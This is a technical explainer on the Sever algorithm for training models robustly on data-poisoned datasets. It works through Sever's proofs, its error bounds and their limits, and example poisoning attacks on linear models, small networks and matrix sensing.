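Sever needs the uniform version because its removals are permanent. Suppose that ε = 1% and that a different 1% of the clean examples have extreme gradients at each of 50 successive parameter values. Each parameter value has a pointwise good set that contains 99% of the data. But if Sever removes the extreme examples each time, it will have deleted half of the clean data after 50 rounds. The proof limits the total number of clean examples that Sever removes, and it can do so only if the same clean examples are well-behaved throughout.

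The more direct method, which estimates the gradient robustly at every training step, needs only pointwise good sets, because it can ignore an example at one w and still use it at the next. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that this method works under weaker assumptions than Sever.

Gao and colleagues warn that Sever may not converge if the good set changes. Sever always stops within n rounds, so the danger is that by then it will have deleted too much clean data to give an accurate result.

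### Clean gradients with a few large singular values

The covariance condition uses a single σ² for every direction, so the direction with the largest clean variance determines its value. Diakonikolas and colleagues call this a weakness. The top singular value appeared to be small in their datasets, but they note that real data often have a few large singular values and many small ones.

For example, suppose clean gradients have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in all the others, and ε = 1%. The user has to set σ² = 100, which gives a threshold of 1,200. An adversary can then plant examples that shift the mean in one of the low-variance directions by about 3.5 without triggering the filter. If every direction had variance 1, the threshold would be 12 and the largest undetected shift would be about 0.33.

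Choosing a smaller σ does not solve the problem. With σ² = 1, the filter would keep removing examples until the variance along the noisy direction fell to 12. If the gradients along that direction follow a bell curve, the filter would delete more than half of the clean data.

The version of Sever that removes a fixed fraction of examples in each round has no threshold, but it can score examples along the wrong direction. Suppose the clean gradients have a variance of 100 in one direction, and the planted gradients sit at distance 50 in a low-variance direction. The planted gradients raise the variance there to only about 26, so the top singular vector stays on the high-variance direction. If they have no component along it, their scores are close to zero and the filter removes only clean examples.

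Recent measurements suggest that neural networks have gradients of this kind. *DOME* (Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) trained a small image classifier with 78,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. After ten passes through the data, it estimated the covariance of the centred per-example gradients, the matrix that Sever examines. About ten eigenvalues were very large, those up to about the hundredth were moderately large, and the rest were fairly flat. Nobody had planted outliers in the data, so this pattern came from ordinary training.

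The number of very large eigenvalues matches the number of classes, which suggests that differences between classes cause many of them. Filtering each class separately, as Sever does, would remove the differences between class averages. Nicolas and colleagues did not measure variance within single classes, so it isn't clear how many large eigenvalues would remain.

They also found that removing these directions from the training updates did not slow learning, although the directions contained most of the gradients' length. This is bad for Sever because directions that contribute little to training would determine σ, and therefore how much an adversary can shift the gradient in the directions that matter more.

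*GradPCA* (2025) detects inputs unlike a network's training data. It relies on a similar pattern, in which the gradients of a trained network's output lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. For a network with a single output, the gradient of the loss is the output gradient multiplied by a number, so loss gradients lie close to the same subspace.

For language models the evidence is less direct. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) computed one gradient per text sequence for a single weight matrix and compared the singular values across variants of a 12-layer model. How strongly the gradients concentrated in a few directions depended on the architecture and the weight matrix. The paper did not centre the gradients, so the largest singular value may partly reflect the average gradient, and the results do not supply a value of σ for Sever. The results do suggest that a σ measured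 on one model may be wrong for another.

Diakonikolas and colleagues hoped for a version of Sever that could exploit a few large singular values, which make the existing version less effective. They also suggested changing the data representation, since Sever works best with many roughly independent features that each help predict the answer. A neural network could learn such features if its training objective rewarded independence. But an adversary could poison that training too, so they proposed learning the features on a separate dataset known to be free of outliers.

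## What does Sever guarantee, and why?

Sever's guarantee concerns the slope of the clean loss at the parameters it returns. For data that contain a good set, and a base learner that always returns a γ-approximate stationary point, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2.1 that, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a

(γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate stationary point of the clean loss f̄.

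At the returned w, no allowed direction lowers the clean loss faster than γ + Kσ√ε, where K is a constant. The theorem doesn't specify K, but the proof gives a value of about 7.5 when ε is small. The 9/10 probability is only over the filter's random cutoffs.

The number of dimensions d does not appear in this bound and affects only how many examples are needed for the two conditions to hold. The theorem doesn't require convexity, because the proof uses only gradients at the points where the base learner stops, not the shape of the loss between them. Longer training reduces γ but not the second term, so reducing γ far below σ√ε helps little.

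In the proof, the bad points are the examples outside the good set, and there are at most εn of them. The proof first shows that Sever is unlikely to delete many good points, and then that the bad points left when the filter stops cannot do much harm.

### Bad points hold at least half of the total score

Let S be the set of examples left in some round, with k good points and b bad ones, and suppose it still contains at least two thirds of the data. Let s be the distance between the average gradient over S and the average over the good points in S, after all gradients are projected onto the top singular vector v. By the first lemma, if the average score exceeds 12σ², the bad points' total score is at least as large as the good points' total.

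The average score of the good points in S is their variance along v plus s². The full good set has variance at most σ² along v, and S still contains at least half of it. Deleting up to half of a set can at most double its variance, so the average good score is at most 2σ² + s².

**When the shift is small (s² ≤ 4σ²)**, the average good score is at most 6σ², which is less than half of the overall average. The good points therefore hold less than half of the total score, and the bad points hold the rest.

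**Large shift, s² > 4σ².** Now 2σ² is less than s²/2, so the good scores add up to at most 1.5ks². The good points' average lies at distance s from the overall average, so the bad points' average must lie at distance ks/b on the other side to balance it. The average of squares is never below the square of the average, so the bad scores add up to at least

b · (ks/b)² = (k/b) · ks².

This is larger than 1.5ks² whenever good points outnumber bad ones by at least 1.5 to 1.

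The earlier example with 9,000 clean points, 1,000 outliers and σ² = 1.5 illustrates both cases. With the outliers at distance 15, the shift is 1.5 and its square, 2.25, is below 4σ² = 6. The clean points' scores add up to 29,250 and the outliers' scores to 182,250. With the outliers at distance 50, the shift is 5 and its square, 25, is above 6. The clean points' scores now add up to 234,000, almost all of it because the outliers have moved the average away from the clean points, but the outliers' scores add up to 2,025,000.

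The variance step of the printed proof has 3/2 where it should have 2/3, but the lemma is still correct. *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (Rohatgi and Syrgkanis, 2021) extends Sever to a family of estimation methods from econometrics and proves the lemma again with every set size written out. It uses a threshold of 24 times the variance bound, but the split at 4σ² above shows that 12 times is enough.

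### Why Sever rarely deletes too many good points

The random cutoff removes points from each group in proportion to the group's total score, so by the lemma, each round removes at least as many bad points as good ones in expectation.

To extend this to the whole run, let N be the number of bad points kept plus the number of good points lost. At the start, N is at most εn. Removing a bad point lowers N by one and removing a good point raises it by one, so the expected value of N after a round, given everything that has happened so far, is no higher than its value before. A random sequence with this property is called a supermartingale. A gambler's money in a casino is another example, because it may rise for a while but no bet is expected to increase it.

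The conditions on the good set hold at every w, so the lemma holds at whatever parameters the base learner returns. The argument therefore still holds when retraining changes every score between rounds.

By Ville's inequality, a supermartingale that cannot go below zero is unlikely to rise far above its starting value. If we stop the run when N first reaches 10εn, or let it finish if N never does, the expected final value of N is still at most εn. If N reaches 10εn with probability p, that expected value is also at least p · 10εn, so p is at most 1/10. So with probability at least 9/10, N stays below 10εn throughout, and Sever removes at most 10εn good points and εn bad ones, or 11εn in all.

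The lemma applies only while at least two thirds of the data remain, so N might stop being a supermartingale after a very bad round. Rohatgi and Syrgkanis therefore freeze the value of N if the data ever shrink below that size. The frozen sequence is always a supermartingale, and if ε is small enough, the data never shrink that far in any run where the sequence stays below the limit. Diakonikolas and Kane achieve the same by ending the analysis at the first violation, although their survey uses the term "sub-martingale", which normally means a sequence that tends to rise.

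A failure rate of one in ten is high for a security measure. The same inequality gives other rates, and *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025) states the general form, which is that N stays below Cεn with probability at least 1 − 1/C. But 99% confidence requires C = 100, and Sever could then lose up to 100εn good points.

Repeating the run is more efficient. The rest of the proof involves no chance, so the guarantee holds in every run that ends with at least (1 − 11ε)n examples. Rohatgi and Syrgkanis use such a check in their own algorithm, counting the surviving examples and starting again with fresh random cutoffs if too few remain. Three attempts reduce the chance of failure to one in 1,000. The check requires an upper bound on ε, which Sever otherwise does not need.

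### What a small variance proves

When Sever stops, the gradients of the remaining examples have variance at most 12σ² in every direction. The next step in the proof is to show that the average of these gradients is close to the clean gradient.

The tool is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If m numbers have squares that add up to Q, the numbers themselves add up to at most √(mQ). Three differences separate the average over the remaining examples from ∇f̄(w), and each can be bounded along an arbitrary unit direction:

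- **Bad points kept.** There are at most εn of them, and the squared deviations of all remaining examples from their average add up to at most 12σ²n. The bad points' deviations therefore add up to at most √(εn · 12σ²n) = σn√(12ε). For small ε, leaving them out changes the average by at most about 3.5σ√ε.
- **Good points lost.** If all εn bad points are still present, at most 9εn good points are missing, since N is at most 10εn. The squared deviations in the good set add up to at most σ²n, so restoring the missing points changes the average by at most about 3σ√ε.
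- **Sampling error.** The mean condition puts the average over the full good set within σ√ε of the clean gradient.

The total is about 7.5σ√ε. If fewer bad points remain, more good ones may be missing, but the total is then smaller.

The last step uses the fact that the base learner returned w as a γ-approximate stationary point of the average loss on exactly these examples, so that average falls no faster than γ in any allowed direction. The clean gradient differs from the average gradient by at most 7.5σ√ε, so the clean loss falls no faster than γ + 7.5σ√ε in any allowed direction. This step requires the filter to test the same examples and the same w that the base learner just used. If Sever removed points after its final fit and did not retrain, the average gradient over the remaining points might no longer be near zero.

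The published proof uses the same approach but measures deviations from the clean gradient instead of the sample average, so the unknown error appears on both sides of an inequality. Some factors of n are missing in its final lines, but this doesn't affect the result. The constants in published versions can be much larger than 7.5. For gradients with variance at most σ², the constants of Rohatgi and Syrgkanis give a bound of about 93σ√ε on the distance between the two sample averages. They say they did not try to keep constants small.

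This part of the proof doesn't depend on how the points were removed, so it also applies to the simpler version of Sever that deletes a fixed fraction in each round. With the regression settings, that version removes about 2εn points in total. The user can then refit the model on the remaining data and compute the gradients' variance along their top singular direction. If that variance is at most 12σ², the same calculation gives an error bound of about 5.9σ√ε, with no failure probability. If the variance is σ², the bound is about 3.4σ√ε.

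### How large can ε be?

The first lemma assumes that at least two thirds of the data remains, and Sever may remove up to 11εn examples. The proof as written therefore requires 11ε ≤ 1/3, so ε can be at most about 3%. Theorem 2.1 does not include this limit, although the corollaries for convex losses require ε to be below an unspecified constant.

The theorem needs some limit on ε, the fraction of outliers. Suppose that 25% of the points are outliers at a single location, a very large distance R from the clean data. The overall mean lies R/4 from the clean points and 3R/4 from the outliers, so the scores are about R²/16 and 9R²/16. The random cutoff falls below the clean scores with probability 1/9, or about 11%, and Sever then deletes the entire dataset. This failure rate makes the theorem false at ε = 25%.

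Whether the guarantee can be proved for ε between 3% and 25% depends partly on how the proof handles its constants. At ε = 7%, N may reach 70% of n, so if all the bad points remain, the remaining good points may make up as few as 30% of the examples. Their variance can be up to 3.1σ². If the lemma's two cases are divided at s² = 2.9σ² instead of 4σ², the average good score in the first case is still at most 6σ². In the second case, the good scores add up to at most 2.1ks² and the bad ones to at least 4.3ks². The lemma also holds if fewer bad points and fewer good ones remain, so the proof extends to 7% with the same threshold, but the resulting error bound is weak, at about 3.4σ.

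Much of the remaining restriction comes from the random cutoff. In the reweighting version, every round is certain to remove at least as much weight from bad points as from good ones. N, now measured in weight, therefore never rises above εn, and the total weight removed is at most 2εn. At least two thirds of the weight remains for any ε up to 1/6, and the constant falls from 7.5 to about 4.6. The base learner has to accept weighted examples, which most training procedures can do.

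Other analyses of the filter also reach beyond 3%. Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, cover ε up to 10% for a reweighting filter and say they did not try to raise that figure. They avoid supermartingales by using a standard result from online learning, where an algorithm adjusts weights after seeing a new list of losses in each round. The algorithm's average loss is at most about 1.5 times that of any fixed set of weights, plus a term that shrinks as the rounds accumulate. They treat the outlier scores as the losses and compare the filter with fixed weights spread over the good points. The filter's weighted average score equals the top variance, so the bound implies that this variance is small in at least one round. The algorithm returns the result of the best round.

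*Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* (2022) analyses a randomised filter that removes one point at a time. Its proof covers corrupted fractions below 1/12, about 8%, and numerical experiments suggest that this limit is an artefact of the proof. Both results concern a fixed set of points, so they apply directly to a method that filters at every training step but not to Sever, whose gradients change with each refit. They still show that filtering in general is not limited to 3% corruption.

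The threshold of 12σ² is also higher than necessary when ε is small. At ε = 1%, at least 89% of the examples remain as good points, so their variance is at most about 1.1σ². The bad points are so few that the large-shift case applies even to very small shifts, and the lemma then works with a threshold of about 2.3σ². In the simplest attack, with all outliers at one point and a clean variance of σ² in every direction, this reduces the largest shift that doesn't trigger the filter from 0.33σ to about 0.12σ. To use the lower threshold, the user needs to know that ε is at most 1%, and σ² has to bound the variance in the finite sample.

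### Why no method can beat √ε under a variance bound

The proof that an error of order σ√ε is unavoidable compares two clean distributions on the number line. The first puts all its mass at 0. The second puts mass 1 − ε at 0 and mass ε at σ/√ε. Its mean is

ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε,

and its variance is σ²(1 − ε), which is within the bound.

An adversary can replace the points at σ/√ε with zeros if the data come from the second distribution, and do nothing if they come from the first. (A finite sample may contain slightly more than εn such points, so the exact argument uses a mass a little below ε.) The learner sees only zeros in both cases and must give the same answer. Since the true means differ by σ√ε, that answer is wrong by at least σ√ε/2 for one of the distributions. Comparing the second distribution with its mirror image, which has its distant mass at −σ/√ε, doubles this bound to σ√ε.

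The same example applies to training. With the loss ½(w − x)², the clean gradient at w is w minus the true mean, so the clean gradient at the returned parameters is as large as the error in the estimated mean. More data, more computation or a better filter would not reduce this error, because the adversary has made the distributions indistinguishable.

Gao and colleagues prove a related limit for general convex losses. If D is the diameter of the allowed region, no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss of smaller order than Dσ(√ε + √(d/n)), up to logarithmic factors. The √(d/n) term is ordinary sampling error.

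The table compares the mirror-image lower bound with the error that the proof guarantees for Sever. The guaranteed values use the exact set sizes, so they are slightly higher than 7.5σ√ε, and they leave out γ.

| ε | Unavoidable for any method | Guaranteed for Sever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03σ | 0.24σ |
| 1% | 0.10σ | 0.78σ |
| 3% | 0.17σ | 1.51σ |

At ε = 1%, the simple attack shifts the average by 0.33σ without triggering the filter, so Sever's worst case is between 0.33σ and 0.78σ. Sever is therefore within a factor of about eight of the best possible method, and that factor does not grow with the dimension.

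Sever's guarantee is less impressive in moderate dimensions. Discarding gradients by length allows a shift of about ε√d·σ, which at ε = 1% exceeds Sever's bound of 0.78σ only when d is above roughly 6,000. Below that, the proof alone does not show that Sever beats the length filter, so any evidence that it does has to come from experiments. For a model with a million parameters, the length filter allows a shift of 10σ, while Sever's bound is still 0.78σ if there are enough examples for the two conditions to hold.

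### Which assumptions allow a smaller error?

The example with mass at σ/√ε works because a variance bound allows a few clean points to lie very far out. Stronger tail assumptions rule this out. If the fourth moment is at most Cσ⁴ in every direction, a mass ε at distance D contributes εD⁴ to that moment, so D can be at most σ(C/ε)^(1/4). Removing that mass moves the mean by at most order σε^(3/4), instead of σ√ε. With bounded k-th moments, the exponent is 1 − 1/k, which approaches 1 as k grows.

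Diakonikolas and Kane list the errors that efficient algorithms achieve for mean estimation under assumptions like these. The last column of the table omits constant factors and sets σ = 1.

| Assumption on the clean data | Order of the error | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² | √ε | 0.10 |
| Known covariance, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Known covariance, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 |
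| Gaussian with known covariance, adversary only adds points | ε | 0.010 |

For Gaussian data, how hard it is to reduce the error from ε√log(1/ε) to ε depends on the adversary. If the adversary can delete clean points as well as add poisoned ones, the broad class of algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages needs more than polynomial time to beat ε√log(1/ε).

The efficient methods in the table need the covariance because smaller shifts add less variance and are harder to detect. A shift of s adds variance of about s²/ε. For s = σε^(3/4), that is σ²√ε, or 10% of the clean variance when ε is 1%. A filter can detect a 10% increase only if the clean variance is known to within about 10%. An upper bound of σ² is not enough, because if the true variance in some direction is σ²/2, an adversary can add σ²/2 without exceeding the bound. This permits a shift of about σ√(ε/2), so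 the error is again of order √ε, however light the tails are.

This is a serious obstacle for gradients, whose covariance changes with w. In linear regression, the variance of the clean gradients grows with the distance from w*, so knowing it exactly would mean knowing how far the current parameters are from w*. For Gaussian data with unknown covariance, Diakonikolas and Kane describe a method that starts from a crude upper bound on the covariance, uses it to filter, obtains a better bound and repeats. For regression with Gaussian inputs, Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart developed specialised algorithms with nearly optimal error.

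Diakonikolas and colleagues would also have preferred an error closer to ε for Sever itself. At the time, every robust mean estimation algorithm that improved on √ε either assumed something as strong as a Gaussian distribution or used sum-of-squares optimisation, which requires too much computation for large datasets. Sever relies on a mean-estimation filter, so its error can improve on √ε only if the filter's error does.

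## What is an approximate stationary point worth?

Sever's guarantee limits how steeply the clean loss can still fall at the returned parameters w. Users care more about the excess loss, the gap between the clean loss at w and the lowest clean loss attainable (although an attack on a few chosen inputs can do harm while this average stays low). How tightly a small slope limits that gap depends on the shape of the clean loss. Write the slope limit as

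δ = γ + Kσ√ε,

where γ is the tolerance of the base learner and K is the constant from the proof of stationarity, about 7.5 when ε is small.

### From slope to loss

Suppose the allowed region is convex, and let w* be the parameter value in it with the lowest clean loss. Let g(t) be the clean loss at distance t along the straight line from w to w*, which has length ℓ. The slope at w, g′(0), is at least −δ, because Sever's guarantee covers every allowed direction. The slope at w*, g′(ℓ), is at most 0, since otherwise a small step back towards w would lower the loss below its minimum.

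If the clean loss is convex, its slope never decreases along the line. It therefore stays between −δ and 0, and the loss falls by at most δℓ. Two points in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so

excess loss ≤ 2rδ = 2r(γ + Kσ√ε).

A stronger result holds if the clean loss is ξ-strongly convex, which means that its slope rises by at least ξ per unit of distance along any line. The slope starts no lower than −δ and ends no higher than 0, so the line can't be longer than δ/ξ. After a distance t the slope is at least −δ + ξt, and adding this up along the line gives

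excess loss ≤ δℓ − ½ξℓ² ≤ δ²/(2ξ).

Diakonikolas and colleagues state these results without constants, as O((σ√ε + γ)r) for convex losses and O((εσ² + γ²)/ξ) for strongly convex ones. In the strongly convex case, their lemma has a distance bound twice as large and a loss bound four times as large, because it also covers the case where w* is only approximately stationary.

The table uses σ = 1, ε = 1%, ξ = 1 and γ = 0. At this ε, the exact set sizes in the proof give K ≈ 7.8.

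| Quantity | Bound | With K ≈ 7.8 | Unavoidable for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess loss, convex, r = 1 | 0.2K | 1.56 | 0.1 |
| Excess loss, convex, r = 10 | 2K | 15.6 | 1 |
| Excess loss, strongly convex | 0.005K² | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| Distance to w*, strongly convex | 0.1K | 0.78 | 0.1 |

The last column's entry for convex losses comes from the example f_i(w) = −x_i·w on the interval from −r to r. An adversary can hide whether the mean of x is σ√ε or −σ√ε, and the best w is r in the first case and −r in the second. Whatever the learner returns, its excess loss is at least rσ√ε in one of the two cases. Gao and colleagues reach this order with robust gradient descent, so only constants and logarithmic factors can still be improved. The last two rows come from the earlier limit on estimating a mean, where an error of σ√ε adds σ²ε/2 to the loss.

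The bound for convex losses does not explicitly depend on the number of parameters d, but the radius r can grow with d. If each of 10,000 parameters may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the region has a radius of 100 and the bound in the first row rises from 1.56 to 156. In *Robust Regression Revisited*, Jambulapati, Li and colleagues (2021) point out that the search radius may depend on the dimension, and study regularised problems to avoid this dependence.

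A ridge penalty of ½λ‖w‖² makes any convex loss λ-strongly convex. The penalty also moves the minimum, but the cost of that is at most ½λ‖w*‖². If the gradient conditions hold with the same σ everywhere, the excess loss without the penalty is then at most

δ²/(2λ) + ½λ‖w*‖²,

and choosing λ = δ/‖w*‖ reduces this to δ‖w*‖. The length of the best parameter vector has replaced the radius of the search region. The user has to guess that length to set λ, though a wrong guess by a factor of two raises the bound by only 25%.

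### Repeated runs on smaller regions

Under squared loss, the bound on the clean gradients' standard deviation grows with distance from w*, as σ₀ + σ₁‖w − w*‖. The excess loss after a single run therefore depends on r, even when the loss is strongly convex.

The repeated runs that Diakonikolas and colleagues use for such losses remove this dependence. Suppose the user knows that w* lies in a ball of radius ρ. No point in the ball is more than 2ρ from w*, so σ = σ₀ + 2σ₁ρ is large enough for the whole ball. By the distance bound for strongly convex losses, a run of Sever returns a point within

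ρ′ = (γ + Kσ₀√ε)/ξ + (2Kσ₁√ε/ξ)·ρ

of w*. The next run covers only the part of the original region within ρ′ of this point, with σ lowered to match.

The radius shrinks by a constant factor per run as long as 2Kσ₁√ε is below ξ and ρ is still large. The slope of the clean loss grows by at least ξ per unit of distance from w*, while the slope that an adversary can conceal grows by at most 2Kσ₁√ε per unit of radius. When ξ is larger, an adversary cannot make parameters far from w* appear stationary. The radius settles near (γ + Kσ₀√ε)/(ξ − 2Kσ₁√ε), which does not depend on r, and the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of rξ/(γ + σ₀√ε).

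In the earlier regression example, with standard normal inputs and a noise level of 0.1, the clean gradients have variance at most 0.01 + 2‖w − w*‖², and the curvature ξ is 1. With ε = 0.1% and γ = 0, the proof gives K√ε ≈ 0.24. If the starting ball has radius 10, the guaranteed distance to w* falls as follows.

| Runs of Sever | Guaranteed distance to w* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
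| 15 | 0.044 |
| Limit | 0.033 |

The limit is close to 0.024, the value for a filter that could use the gradient variance at w* from the start.

With these constants, the procedure is guaranteed to work only for very small ε. At ε = 1%, the factor multiplying the radius is about 2.2, so the guaranteed distance would grow with each run. The factor drops below 1 only when ε is under about 0.2%. Real attacks may do much less damage than the proof allows. The region could then shrink safely at higher ε, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

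Using more independent runs also makes it more likely that at least one fails. Each run succeeds with probability at least 9/10, and ten independent runs at that rate would all succeed only 35% of the time. The user can avoid this by leaving points removed in one run out of all later runs. The supermartingale argument, which limits how many good points the filter deletes, then covers all the runs together, and the probability that they all succeed stays at least 9/10.

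### The rate for linear regression

Suppose the inputs have bounded fourth moments and an average square between μ and L in every direction, and the noise has variance η². Then the curvature of the loss is at least μ, and the clean gradients at w* have variance at most η²L. After the repeated runs, the distance to w* is of order η√(Lε)/μ and the excess loss is of order η²(L/μ)ε. When μ, L and η all equal 1, the distance is of order √ε.

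Diakonikolas and colleagues' informal statement of this result omits the lower limit μ, but the full theorem requires μ to be at least of order √ε when L = 1. Some lower limit is necessary because data cannot determine a parameter whose input never varies. Without a lower limit, the theorem guarantees only an excess loss of order √ε, with a factor that grows with r².

The ratio κ = L/μ measures how unevenly the inputs vary. Jambulapati and colleagues measure the error in a fitted model's predictions, √E[((w − w*)·x)²], and credit Sever with an error of order ηκ√ε. They seem to have converted Sever's bound on parameter distance into a bound on prediction error, which makes the result √κ times larger than necessary. The excess loss is half the squared prediction error, so Sever's bound on excess loss gives a prediction error of order η√(κε). For κ = 10, η = 1 and ε = 0.1%, the bound is 0.10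 instead of 0.32, ignoring constants.

Jambulapati and colleagues present η√(κε) as the improved rate of their own algorithm, which also builds on Sever. Its clearer advantages are that it tolerates ε up to order 1/κ instead of 1/κ² and needs about d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ examples instead of d⁵/ε². With d = 400 and ε = 10%, that means about 164 million examples instead of 10¹⁵, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best possible error does not depend on κ, but the only efficient algorithms known in 2021 to reach it used sum-of-squares optimisation, which took much longer to run and required stronger assumptions.

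### Why classification has a weaker exponent

For hinge and logistic loss, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the excess loss is at most of order ε^(1/4), with an extra factor of √log(1/ε) for logistic loss. Reducing ε by a factor of 16 only halves ε^(1/4) but divides √ε by four.

Neither loss is strongly convex, so the bound of order r√ε applies, and it favours a small search region. But the best classifier may have a very long parameter vector, because lengthening w moves correctly classified examples further past the margin. A small region excludes such vectors. To measure what this costs under hinge loss, shorten w* to length r. An example with |w·x| > 1 after the shortening has a loss no higher than before, because it either still costs nothing or lies on the wrong side by less. The loss can rise only for examples within distance 1/r of the decision boundary, and by at most 2 for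 each of them. If no more than a fraction of order 1/r of the inputs lies that close to any such boundary, the total excess loss is of order

r√ε + 1/r.

The two terms are equal at r = ε^(−1/4), where each is ε^(1/4). As ε falls, the radius r must grow to reduce the error from shortening w*, and this growth offsets part of the gain from having fewer poisoned examples.

The constants also make the bound useless for ε above about 0.01%. For standard normal inputs, the fraction of examples near the boundary is at most about 0.8/r, so the bound is roughly 15r√ε + 1.6/r. With the best choice of r, this is 9.8ε^(1/4), or 3.1 at ε = 1%. The untrained classifier w = 0 has a hinge loss of exactly 1 on every example, so its excess loss is never above 1. The assumption about inputs near the boundary can also fail in practice. In a spam dataset with word counts as features, most emails do not contain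 a given word, so they lie exactly on the plane where its count is zero.

The weaker exponent applies only if nothing limits the length of w*. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) proves an error of order ‖w*‖σζ√ε for convex losses on linear predictors, where σ² bounds the variance of the inputs and ζ is the steepest slope of the loss. The result also allows the test distribution to differ from the training distribution, and ordinary training on contaminated data is the special case where the two are the same. The algorithm needs about d/ε examples and can handle the kink in hinge loss. Its error depends on the distance from the starting point to w*, not on the size of the search region, so a classifier with ‖w*‖ = 1 gets the √ε rate. The bound has the same form as in the ridge calculation above, but it doesn't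 assume that one good set of gradients works at every w.

### When the loss is not convex

Sever's theorem also covers nonconvex losses, but a slope of zero can then occur at a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A very small neural network provides an example. It multiplies a single input x by two parameters, so its prediction is uvx. Suppose that x is standard normal and that clean responses equal x. The clean loss is then

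½(uv − 1)²,

which is zero wherever uv = 1. At u = v = 0 the loss is 0.5 and the slope is zero. Moving along u = v lowers the loss, and moving along u = −v raises it.

Training on clean data is unlikely to end there, because almost any small disturbance pushes the parameters away. An adversary can make them stay. Let 1% of the examples have x = −99 and y = 1. The average training loss becomes

½·0.99(uv − 1)² + ½·0.01(99uv + 1)² = 0.5 + 49.5(uv)².

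The planted examples have cancelled the term that lowered the training loss for positive uv, so the loss is lowest at uv = 0. A small ridge penalty makes u = v = 0 the only minimum. The per-example gradient is x(uvx − y) times the vector (v, u), so at this minimum it is zero for every example, planted or clean. All the outlier scores are therefore zero, and Sever returns a model that predicts 0 for every input. This model satisfies the guarantee because the gradient of the clean loss is also exactly zero at u = v = 0.

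A stationary point can also be a poor local minimum. For example, the clean loss (w² − 1)² + 0.2w has a minimum of about −0.2 near w = −1 and a worse one of about 0.2 near w = 1. If each round of training starts from the previous round's parameters, planted examples can push the model toward the worse minimum, and it may stay there even after the filter has removed them all.

### Checking curvature as well as slope

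In *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing*, Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024) rule out saddles with a pronounced downward curve by looking for an approximate second-order stationary point, where the gradient is short and no direction has curvature below a small negative number. The lowest curvature in any direction is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives. In the small network, the Hessian of the clean loss at u = v = 0 has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the loss curves downward along the eigenvector for −1.

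Their algorithm treats each example's Hessian as a list of d² numbers. At each step, it robustly estimates the mean of the gradients and the mean of these lists. It follows the estimated gradient downhill if that gradient is long enough, and otherwise moves along a direction of negative curvature. If the variance in every direction is at most σ_g² for clean gradients and σ_H² for clean Hessian lists, the algorithm ends at a point where the gradient has length O(σ_g√ε) and no curvature is below −O(σ_H√ε). The theorem also requires bounded, smooth losses and parameters that stay inside a bounded region.

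Robust mean estimation in k dimensions takes about k/ε examples, so estimating the Hessian, which has d² entries, takes about d²/ε. For d = 400 and ε = 10%, that is 1.6 million examples, compared with 4,000 for the gradient. A 2019 method estimated only gradients and needed a number of examples proportional to d, but its curvature error grew with the dimension, on the order of (εd)^(1/5).

Li and colleagues apply their method to low-rank matrix sensing, where the task is to recover an unknown low-rank p-by-p matrix M* from measurements y_i = ⟨A_i, M*⟩ + noise. Each A_i is a known matrix of random normal entries, and ⟨A_i, M*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. An adversary may change both the measurements and the sensing matrices A_i. The learner writes its estimate as UUᵀ, where the number of columns in U equals the rank of M*, and minimises the squared prediction error. This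 loss isn't convex in U, but earlier work showed that all its second-order stationary points are global minima when the data are clean.

At U = 0 every per-example gradient is zero, just as in the small network. Li and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this. It plants examples that cancel the average of y_iA_i, the only term in the Hessian at that point that depends on M*. In high dimension, random noise makes up most of the planted matrices' length, so a length filter doesn't catch them. However small ε is, a method that filters only gradients would accept U = 0, where the most negative curvature of the clean loss is −2 times the largest singular value of M*.

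Their own algorithm first finds an approximate second-order stationary point, which must lie near a solution. It then switches to gradient descent with robustly estimated gradients. As the estimate of M* improves, the clean gradients vary less, which makes the gradient estimates more accurate and lets the next step get closer to the solution. Sever's repeated runs on smaller regions rely on the same feedback. Without measurement noise, the clean gradients do not vary at the solution, so the algorithm can recover M* to any accuracy despite the corrupted examples. With moderate noise of standard deviation σ, the error is of order κσ√ε, where κ is now an upper bound on the largest singular value of M* divided by the smallest nonzero one.

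However, the tolerable ε is tiny. It must be of order 1/(κ·rank)³ or less, and the analysis requires κ to be at least 36. Even for a rank-one matrix, this limits ε to about 0.002% times an unspecified constant.

The number of examples, about p²·rank²/ε, is probably close to what efficient algorithms need. An exponential-time method can succeed with about p·rank/ε. But for rank-one matrices, Li and colleagues prove a lower bound for algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages. To bring the error below order ε^(1/4), such an algorithm needs either averages so precise that estimating them takes close to p² examples, or a number of averages that grows exponentially with a power of p.

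For some simpler models, a good starting point can replace the Hessian estimates. Das, Chatterjee and Batra (2026), in *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes*, study responses of the form y = f(β*·x) + noise, where f is known, β* has length 1 and the inputs are standard normal. This model is a single neuron, and f can be GELU or Swish, two activation functions common in modern networks. They prove that the clean loss is convex within a fixed distance of β*, and that this distance does not depend on the dimension d. A robust spectral method estimates β* as the top eigenvector of a matrix of weighted averages. Its error is of order ε^(1/4), so the estimate is inside the convex region if ε is small enough. Robust gradient descent then reduces the error to order σ√ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, using a number of examples roughly proportional to d. The proof relies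 on normally distributed inputs and covers only one neuron, so it does not extend to the networks that use these activation functions.

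## How well did Sever work in experiments?

Most real datasets are too small for Sever's guarantee to cover, so only experiments can show whether it works on them. Diakonikolas and colleagues first tested Sever on linear models, where it limited the damage better than six simpler approaches. In later tests on neural networks, with different attacks, Sever undid less than half of the damage.

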